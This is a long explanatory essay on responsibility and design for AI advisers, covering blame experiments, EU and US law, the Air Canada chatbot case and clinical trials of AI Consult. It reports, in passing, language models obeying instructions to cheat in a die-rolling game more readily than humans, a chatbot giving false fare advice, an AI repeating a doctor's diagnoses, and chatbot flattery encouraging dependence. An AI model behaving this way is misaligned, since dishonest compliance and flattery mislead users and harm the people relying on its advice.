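When responsibility is hard to place, people often assign it to whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

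One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it had closed and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Early explanations of both accidents focused on human error.

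A clinician who signs an order on an adviser's recommendation is in a similar position, because the order carries her name. Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that they make this problem worse. He found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect, yet the requirement makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid answering for them.

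The person nearest to an accident can still be partly to blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, but American accident investigators also criticised the company for cutting its test crews from two people to one and doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. Vasquez deserves some blame because she could have watched the road, but the case still fits Elish's pattern because the criminal penalty fell on her alone.

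Holding the nearest person responsible can also be useful in practice, because a clinician who expects to answer for an order will probably read it. But this works only if reading it would help her. If she has 30 seconds per order, the threat of blame won't give her more time, and it may lead her to protect herself by accepting whatever the adviser recommends.

### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that laypeople are more willing than philosophers or lawyers to blame AI advisers. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with 200 people each. Participants read about bail decisions in which an AI system or a person either advised the judge or made the decision, then rated the AI or the person on eight notions of responsibility. They blamed the AI about as much as a human in the same role, but they assigned humans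 more responsibility in the sense of having duties, such as an obligation to make sure things go well. They wanted both AIs and humans to justify themselves, whether they advised or decided.

People can hold an AI partly responsible for an outcome even when it only gives warnings. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared car warning systems that used AI with purely mechanical ones. Participants regarded both as tools, but they assigned part of the responsibility only to the systems that used AI. The AI received more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed.

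Awad and colleagues found in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) that if only the driver or only the car made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one that made it. If both did, participants blamed the car less than the driver. This fits Elish's argument that people are often blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. The same may be true of people who take an AI's advice, since advice also does harm mainly when the software makes a mistake and the person doesn't catch it.

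*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors might judge a doctor who received advice from an AI system. A representative sample of 2,000 American adults read one of four versions of a case in which the AI recommended standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. But when the AI recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar benefit. A physician who wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to follow AI advice, and less reason to override it than one might expect. The experiment is only a rough guide to verdicts, because actual jurors would also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

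### Advice, delegation and honesty

People may behave worse when they can share the blame. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* with more than 1,500 people. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more money for reporting a higher number, so they could lie undetected. Some first read advice encouraging honesty or dishonesty, written by either people or an early language model.

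Advice to lie increased lying, but advice to be honest did not increase honesty. The AI's advice had about the same effect as the human advice, and telling participants where the advice came from made no difference. Lying was detectable only in the group averages, because only the participants saw their rolls. The language model was far weaker than today's, and reading one short text isn't much like talking to a chatbot.

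Delegation seems to corrupt people more than advice does. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues used the same kind of die game but let some participants instruct a machine to report for them. About 95 per cent of participants who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote explicit rules for the machine. Among those who only set a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, between 12 and 16 per cent were honest.

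The scale let participants get the machine to cheat without asking it to lie about any particular roll. When they instructed language models in ordinary words, the models obeyed requests for full cheating far more often than human agents did. Task-specific prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually didn't eliminate it.

The two studies used different designs, so their effects aren't directly comparable. Still, someone who takes dishonest advice has to report the false number herself, while someone who sets a goal for a delegate can avoid thinking about the lie. This is a reason to prefer advisers to delegates where people can gain from cheating, such as on a tax return. It also suggests that a delegate's owner should have to state what she wants done, because vague instructions make it easier to avoid feeling responsible.

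### When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

The most important ruling on advice from software concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weight of each factor secret, and said that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score could itself be an automated decision. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* explains that companies had assumed the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them if a human took the last step.

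Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA's processing was plainly automated, so the dispute was about whether a score is a decision. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

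The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally lacked the information to do so. Such scoring is now unlawful unless a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Each exception also requires safeguards, normally including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

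A critic on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) objected that the score became a decision only because of a factual finding about how the bank used it. If the bank had often ignored the score, it would presumably have been mere information, even though SCHUFA would have done the same work. This is awkward for a provider, which may not know how its customers use its recommendations. But the provider can ask them, and it is better placed to find out than OQ was.

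The ruling is relevant to the clinician who accepts 99 of every 100 recommendations. Her software still counts as an adviser because she could refuse. The court considered the applicant's position, and it hardly matters to an applicant that a bank clerk could have ignored the score if clerks almost never do. Both views are reasonable, since the definition of advice helps to decide whether the clinician is to blame, while the ruling determines what the people affected can demand. Noguera expects the ruling to influence health care, insurance, housing and employment, though it covers only credit scores.

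A second ruling, in case C-203/22 in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of how her data had led to the result, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against her rights.

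American courts are approaching the same problem through discrimination law. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, which sells software that screens candidates, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that the software took part in the decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the case. She has not ruled that Workday discriminated, but the case shows that a provider can be sued even when its customers make the final decision.

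### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system makes recommendations. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

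Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, including both duties, to December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices.

An adviser sold for choosing which staff to dismiss would be in the first group. A general chatbot that the warehouse manager asks probably would not, because the classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider intended. Unless it profiles people, a system in a listed area can also be exempt from the rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. Providers of advisers will be tempted to claim this exemption, and C-634/21 shows how a court might respond if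 the "preparation" nearly always determines the decision.

Article 14 partly answers Elish by requiring the provider to give the overseer the means of oversight, and it does not make her liable for what she misses. Its weakness is that a stop button or a training course is easier to inspect than whether she has enough time to think. "Support" could include time, but the Act sets no minimum, so a deployer could formally comply while giving a clinician 30 seconds per order.

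### When the American regulator leaves checking to the clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related question when it decides which advisory software to regulate as a medical device. American law exempts software that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
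2. It works from medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The third criterion favours a list of options over a single instruction. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The adviser in the bladder infection case could therefore name fosfomycin alone without FDA review if no other drug was suitable and the adviser met the remaining criteria.

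Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, since the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can be exempt, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is still a device. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical. Software that advises patients or their carers is also a device, although the agency doesn't enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

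This approach follows the same logic as the argument about responsibility, since the FDA regulates the software only where a trained person can't check its advice. But the fourth criterion covers the software's intended use and what its maker discloses, not whether clinicians actually check the advice. A hospital could buy exempt software intended for unhurried decisions and then have its staff make 120 of them an hour. Neither the FDA nor the clinicians would then have properly reviewed the advice.

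The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA is already considering a different scheme for generative AI. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first dimension of the proposed scheme, a scale that runs from information that doesn't direct action, through information that does, to supervised and then autonomous action. The second, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that warns of a lethal drug interaction could therefore rank as riskier than software that automatically books a blood test.

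Patients may need more protection than clinicians under the regulatory framework the FDA is considering, because they are less able to recognise mistakes, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's paper changes no policy for now, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

### Who pays for a chatbot's wrong advice

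The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on who pays when a chatbot gives wrong advice. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even after travelling. Moffatt bought return flights from Vancouver to Toronto for C$1,630.36 and then applied. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after the trip.

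Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, and so had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site.

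Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt could therefore have checked the advice with one click, which makes the case a good test of the second premise. The tribunal decided that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust the page more than the chatbot. On that reasoning, a person who could have checked advice is responsible for failing to only if it was reasonable to expect her to check.

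Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The legal scholar Hedley (2024) cautioned in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that this is a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The case involved a company advising customers about its own rules, on which it is the obvious authority. Someone who asks a general chatbot about an airline's refunds would have a much weaker claim against the chatbot's provider, which may not owe her the duty an airline owes its customers and usually warns users that its answers can be wrong.

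Someone physically injured by following an AI's advice may also have a claim under product liability, which requires them to prove a defect but not carelessness. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A revised EU directive will treat software as a product from December 2026, though it still excludes mere information. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose is defective software or more like the newspaper.

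### What a record of advice must contain

Moffatt won largely because of a screenshot of the chatbot's exact words. When the airline received it, a representative admitted that the words were misleading. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, produce the contract terms it relied on or give evidence of the bereavement fare. The Civil Resolution Tribunal therefore rejected the contract defence and accepted Moffatt's figure for the fare, reasoning that the airline would have provided a different figure if doing so had helped its case. But few users take screenshots, and most AI advisers deal with more complicated matters than a refund. The table shows what a fuller record would contain if the clinician's patient had a bad reaction.

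| What to record | In the clinician's case | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The exact advice, as it appeared on the screen, and when | One drug in large type, with the alternatives behind a button | Whether the advice was false or misleading |
| The facts the adviser had, and any it knew were missing | The medicines on file, but none from the other hospital | Whether the fault lay in the data or the reasoning |
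| The version of the model and its instructions | The hospital's settings and any preference for certain products | Whether the provider or the hospital introduced the fault |
| The decision-maker's view before the advice | She had already typed "nitrofurantoin" | Whether the advice changed her decision |
| Her response and the conditions she worked in | She signed after eight seconds, with 40 orders waiting | Whether she could have checked or refused |
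| What happened afterwards | The dose, the time and the reaction | Whether the decision caused the harm |

The FDA already recommends part of the second row. It says software should show clinicians which inputs it used and whether any were missing or corrupted, so that they can judge the recommendation when they receive it. Keeping this information afterwards would take little extra work.

The adviser's explanation belongs in the record because the clinician may have relied on it. But it is poor evidence of why the model recommended the drug, since models often leave out what influenced their answers. Investigators can learn more by running the same version of the model again with one fact changed. If it recommends a different drug once they add the missing medicine, the omission probably caused the mistake. Because language models can answer the same question differently each time, investigators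 would have to repeat the test many times with and without the extra fact. The provider would also have to keep old versions of its models available.

Often no single party has the full record of how advice was produced and used. In C-634/21, the credit agency SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, the lender knew how it had used the score, and OQ, the loan applicant, knew neither. A shared reference number for each piece of advice would let a court match the provider's log with the deployer's. The person who received the advice should also be able to keep a copy, because the companies may have an incentive not to preserve theirs. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which is too short for harm that takes a year to appear.

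Detailed records may contain intimate questions about someone's health or marriage, so access needs limits. If managers use the records mainly to punish people, staff will learn to produce ones that look good, for instance by leaving each recommendation on the screen for a minute before signing. But a sparse record can be worse for the clinician than a detailed one. If the hospital keeps only her signature, investigators will see that she approved the drug but may never learn that 40 orders were waiting.

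## When and how to advise a person

A clinician with 40 orders waiting has little attention to spare, so the designer of her AI adviser has to decide which warnings are worth showing her. The designer also has to choose when advice appears, what form it takes, how the adviser states its confidence and how many questions it asks before answering.

### Whether to speak

An adviser should interrupt someone only if the expected improvement in her decision is greater than the cost of the interruption. Suppose it has an objection to a clinician's prescription. Let p be the chance that the objection is right, u the chance that she corrects her plan if it is, and B the benefit of the correction. A mistaken objection can do harm, so let m be the chance that it makes her abandon a good plan, and L the resulting loss. If c is the cost of interrupting her, the adviser should speak when

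p × u × B > (1 − p) × m × L + c

The harms and benefits all need to be measured in the same unit, such as minutes of the clinician's time. Suppose the hospital would give up 50 minutes of her time to prevent one ordinary prescribing mistake. She acts on half of the agent's correct objections and a tenth of its mistaken ones. Each interruption takes two minutes, one to read it and one to remember what she was doing.

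| Chance the objection is right | Expected benefit | Expected harm if it is mistaken | Cost of interrupting | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 | −4 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 3.75 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2 | +8 |

The adviser should stay silent if the chance of a mistake is below about 23 per cent. At 10 per cent, speaking would do more harm than good even if the interruption itself were harmless, because the adviser would mislead her too often. The threshold falls steeply when more is at stake. If the mistake could kill the patient and the hospital values preventing it at 5,000 minutes, the adviser should speak even if the chance is only 3 in 1,000.

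The threshold for objecting rises if the clinician ignores most objections. Suppose that after months of pointless alerts she acts on only a tenth of the correct objections and a fiftieth of the mistaken ones. An objection to an ordinary prescription is then worth making only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

An adviser that follows this rule estimates how likely the clinician is to act on its advice. It must not use that estimate to choose what to recommend, but using it only to decide whether to interrupt her is more defensible. She would still want to know about objections of a kind she usually ignores, so the adviser should leave them where she can find them without being interrupted.

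### Learning when advice helps

The hard part is estimating whether advice will help a particular person with a particular case. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a program to make this estimate. They asked 1,096 online workers to judge 50 real cases each, all with known outcomes, and estimate the chance that the defendant would break the terms of release before trial. A risk algorithm made its own estimates.

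The program used the case, the algorithm's estimate and the worker's first estimate to decide whether to show the worker the algorithm's estimate. It had learned from 6,250 earlier predictions by other people, which showed when the algorithm tended to be closer to the truth. The score below is 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect forecaster would score 1.

| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
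|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random times | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.75, so the unaided workers did badly and almost any advice helped them. The program showed the estimate in 37 per cent of cases and was right about whether to show it 74 per cent of the time. The last row, which relies on knowing the outcomes in advance, shows how much a better program could gain.

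Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. Workers with the program rated 23 per cent of harmless defendants as high-risk, compared with 38 per cent among workers who always saw the estimate. But they rated 51 per cent of defendants who broke their terms as low-risk, compared with 42 per cent. Whether a court should prefer selective advice depends on how bad it considers each mistake. The program applied only part of the rule, because it did not weigh the mistakes by severity or account for the disruption caused by interrupting people.

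Noti and Chen also found what they call a scarcity effect. Among workers who saw the estimate at random times, those who saw it less often followed it more. The correlation was modest (−0.23), but it suggests that unnecessary advice makes later advice a little less effective.

### AI Consult in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, an adviser that interrupts clinicians according to how serious a problem it finds. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built it for clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of study and a year of supervised practice. Whenever a clinician finishes part of a patient's notes, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the notes so far.

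If the model flags no concerns, the user sees a green tick. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the user can open or ignore. Only a serious concern interrupts the user's work, with a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing, though they can keep their plan.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. Clinicians had to press a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. The team then tried reviewing the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early red alerts about gaps in the patient's history were reasonable but so frequent that Penda made them harder to trigger. The software can also run in a "shadow mode", which records the alerts without showing them to anyone. A clinic could use this to find out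 how often an adviser is right before letting it interrupt people.

In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians in 15 clinics, in a study that covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had it.

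The tool made little difference by itself. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4 per cent lower, which could easily be chance, and clinicians who saw the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to about 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the group without the tool.

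Rankings like this encourage clinicians to read the alerts, but they also count a justified refusal as a failure. If a poor rank affected a clinician's pay, refusing would carry a penalty and the alerts would start to resemble orders. The study also has a conflict of interest, since OpenAI paid for it and OpenAI employees helped write it. The physicians judged only the notes and often disagreed about what counted as an error.

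*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult, which tracked patient outcomes and involved 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not show that patients recovered better, although experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly.

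Clinicians often didn't fully follow the tool's advice, which may explain some of the trial's disappointing result. Bad advice is an unlikely explanation, because experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and partly in 57 per cent, and the experts considered 72 per cent of the clinicians' responses unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Treatment also failed so rarely that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

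A two-week follow-up can miss some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer called Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. If Njeri had missed the defect, the child might still have seemed well 14 days later, and the trial would then have counted the visit as a success. One story can't show how often this happens, but clinics want a safety net largely for such rare cases.

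### Before or after the person's own judgement

People who see a suggestion before they have formed a view tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think as they decide, such as a checklist or a required first guess.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion with 199 people. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something that tasted similar. One group answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only after clicking a button. These groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they still followed some when they would have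 done better alone.

The steps had two drawbacks. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction will probably drop them. The steps also helped people less if they didn't enjoy hard thinking.

Making a judgement before seeing an algorithm's advice doesn't guarantee that people will stick with it when it's good. Noti and Chen reanalysed an earlier experiment on bail predictions in which everyone had to guess before seeing the algorithm's estimate. People's first guesses were more accurate than the algorithm's estimate in 36 per cent of cases. In about a third of those cases, they made their guess worse after seeing the estimate.

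A newer trial found no overall advantage in having doctors answer before they see the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. For both groups, the AI then compared the two analyses, marked where they agreed and criticised each diagnosis.

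Doctors scored 75 per cent with ordinary reference sources, 82 per cent when they consulted the AI after answering and 85 per cent when they saw its analysis first. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who consulted it after answering (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 16).

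This result is compatible with the experiment on meals. Buçinca and colleagues focused on what people do when the AI is wrong, whereas the AI in the doctors' trial averaged 87 per cent by itself. As with overrides, making people more resistant to advice helps only if the adviser is wrong often enough.

The AI may also have given worse advice when it went second, because it had read the doctor's answer. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's. It did in 48 per cent of the cases where the doctor went first and in 3 per cent of the cases where the AI went first. An AI that repeats a doctor's view may make her more confident without giving her any new reason to be.

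Designers can avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's, and having the software hide the AI's analysis until she has written down her own. This is a sensible default when she has time to think and may know things that are not in the record. If she has seconds to decide and the AI is much more accurate than she is, she should probably see its advice first.

### The form of the advice

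Kennedy distinguishes two functions of an adviser. In option recommendation, the adviser lists options, recommends one or more and explains why they fit the user's values. In option critique, the user proposes an option and gives her reasons, and the adviser checks them against ethical norms. It may reply with questions for her to investigate, such as whether the packaging of a product she proposes to buy contains disposable plastic or whether the manufacturer exploited its workers.

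*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) is a design framework for AI in headsets and glasses that add images to what the wearer sees. One of the framework's nine roles, the "Advisor", makes the trade-offs between options visible. In Piumsomboon's example, an emergency doctor sees a branching tree of possible treatments, with estimated chances of survival and the uncertainty in each estimate. Labels show which estimates came from the AI and which from another physician.

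Two related roles go beyond this kind of advice. An Agentic Worker drafts an action for approval and carries it out. A Choice Architect arranges the setting of a choice, for example by gently highlighting rest weeks in a calendar and asking for confirmation before the user overrides a rest day. Some users would welcome this, but the highlighting works by making one choice easier to notice, so it is closer to steering than the doctor's tree is.

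| Form | What the manager planning redundancies hears | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Cut the day staff's hours." | She has little time, and the adviser is reliable | She may accept it without thinking |
| Critique | "Your plan gives the night team a second cut." | She has a plan and knows the situation | It can't suggest what she hasn't considered, unless it goes beyond her plan |
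| Question | "Who wasn't at the meeting?" | She has information that the adviser lacks | She may not know the answer or bother to find it |
| Options with arguments | "Here are three ways to save the money, with the case for and against each." | The choice depends on her values | It takes longer to read, and the adviser chooses what to leave out |

Designers can combine these forms. AI Consult starts from the clinician's own plan, as a critique does, but also suggests an action to consider. The AI in the doctors' trial put everyone's diagnoses in one table, with the evidence for and against each. Both systems improved the quality of written decisions, whereas players in the earlier bargaining experiment mostly ignored a Coach that only criticised. A critique may be more useful when it includes a way to fix the problem, but this is a guess, because none of these studies compared the four forms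 directly.

For decisions about values, criticizing a person's plan is better suited than recommending one. Suppose a manager is deciding which jobs to cut. An AI adviser that tells her which ones has already decided how to weigh fairness against cost, but if it only points out that her plan breaks a company rule, she can still decide that the rule is wrong.

### Confidence and reasons

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom examine each explanation an AI adviser gives, because doing so takes effort. People instead form a general impression of the AI, and the mere presence of an explanation can make it seem competent. Explanations may therefore help people detect an adviser's mistakes less than many designers have assumed. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident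 in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice and still raise their average accuracy. Suppose an adviser chooses between two options and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people accept 70 per cent of its right recommendations and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. They decide correctly in 66 cases, 56 by accepting right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by 15 percentage points, people decide correctly in 75 cases, 68 by accepting right advice and 7 by rejecting wrong advice.

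| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 13 |
| Right decisions | 66 | 75 |

The explanations have only made people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. This improves accuracy because the adviser is usually right. If the adviser were right half the time, the same explanations would leave accuracy unchanged. A company that tests its explanations should therefore report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

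A reason is useful if the decision-maker can check it. If an agent recommends fosfomycin as "the best choice given the patient's overall profile", the clinician has nothing to verify. She can ask the patient about other medicines if the agent instead says, "I found no other medicines in the record, and this advice depends on that." Naming the fact that would change the recommendation is particularly useful because the agent may not know whether it is true.

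Statements of confidence help if the adviser is more confident when it is right, as an earlier experiment on AI advice showed, but people may read more into them than the adviser means. In AI Consult, the reviewing physicians found an error in the diagnosis in 46 per cent of visits that ended in red for that category, 35 per cent of those that ended in yellow and 21 per cent of those that ended in green. Green was therefore a good sign, but it did not rule out an error. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30 per cent whatever the colour, so the colours were almost useless for spotting errors there.

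Penda added the green tick because, without it, clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was coming. A plain message such as "review finished" would also have solved that problem, without suggesting that the plan was sound. Where an adviser has a track record, it could also show how often plans with a green tick turned out to need correction, which would be more useful than the model's own estimate of its certainty.

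### Asking before answering

A person who wants advice often doesn't know which facts matter. Clinicians are trained to ask for them, but someone using a chatbot at home may describe a headache and not mention their stiff neck.

Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. Researchers and doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 British participants had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent.

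In the trial, participants often gave the models incomplete information, and sometimes missed or ignored a correct suggestion in the reply. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all of which are now old, and the participants were only pretending to be ill. Newer models may be better at getting the relevant facts from people. But the trial shows that a high score on medical questions is a poor guide to how well a model advises the public, because those questions already include all the relevant facts.

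*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, August 2026) examined how models behave over a longer conversation. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 advised simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Another language model played each distressed person, following one of several detailed psychological profiles.

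All four advisers wrote too much, wrote more than the person they were supposed to be listening to, and proposed solutions before exploring the situation. None was clearly better than the others at calming the person down. Long messages are a problem because acute stress reduces how much someone can take in, which is why human crisis workers listen and calm people before giving information.

A language model also judged the conversations, so the study shows how these models behave with a simulated person, not whether real carers felt worse. The four models were no longer the strongest when the study appeared. The right reply also depends on what the person wants. Someone who asks for the dose of a painkiller should get a reply longer than her question, and could reasonably resent being asked how she feels about it.

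Questions can also burden the person being advised. Penda had to stop AI Consult from asking for details that its clinicians did not routinely collect and tests that its clinics could not perform. An adviser can adapt the interruption rule to decide whether a question is worth asking. It gains nothing by asking if every possible answer would lead to the same advice, but it should ask if one answer, even an unlikely one, would change the advice from "rest at home" to "go to hospital now".

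An adviser can also ask one question at a time, starting with the one that could change its advice most. For the headache, it might first ask whether the pain came on suddenly, then ask about a fever or a stiff neck. When it answers, it should state its assumptions so that the person can correct them.

### Effects over time

People act on personal advice from chatbots. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied about 2,300 people in Britain. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and three quarters of them later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had chatted with the model about their hobbies.

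The three-quarters figure is self-reported, and some of the advice was probably what people already meant to do. Improving wellbeing is also a lot to expect of a single conversation. Someone who follows good advice to book a dental appointment may not feel better for some time. Even so, the result suggests that an adviser shouldn't be judged only by how often people follow its advice. AI Consult has the opposite problem, since its advice was mostly good but clinicians often didn't act on it.

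Heavy use may be a problem in itself. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI (2025) found that those who used a chatbot most each day also reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this does not prove the chatbot was the cause. The experiments on flattery are stronger evidence that a chatbot can make people want to return.

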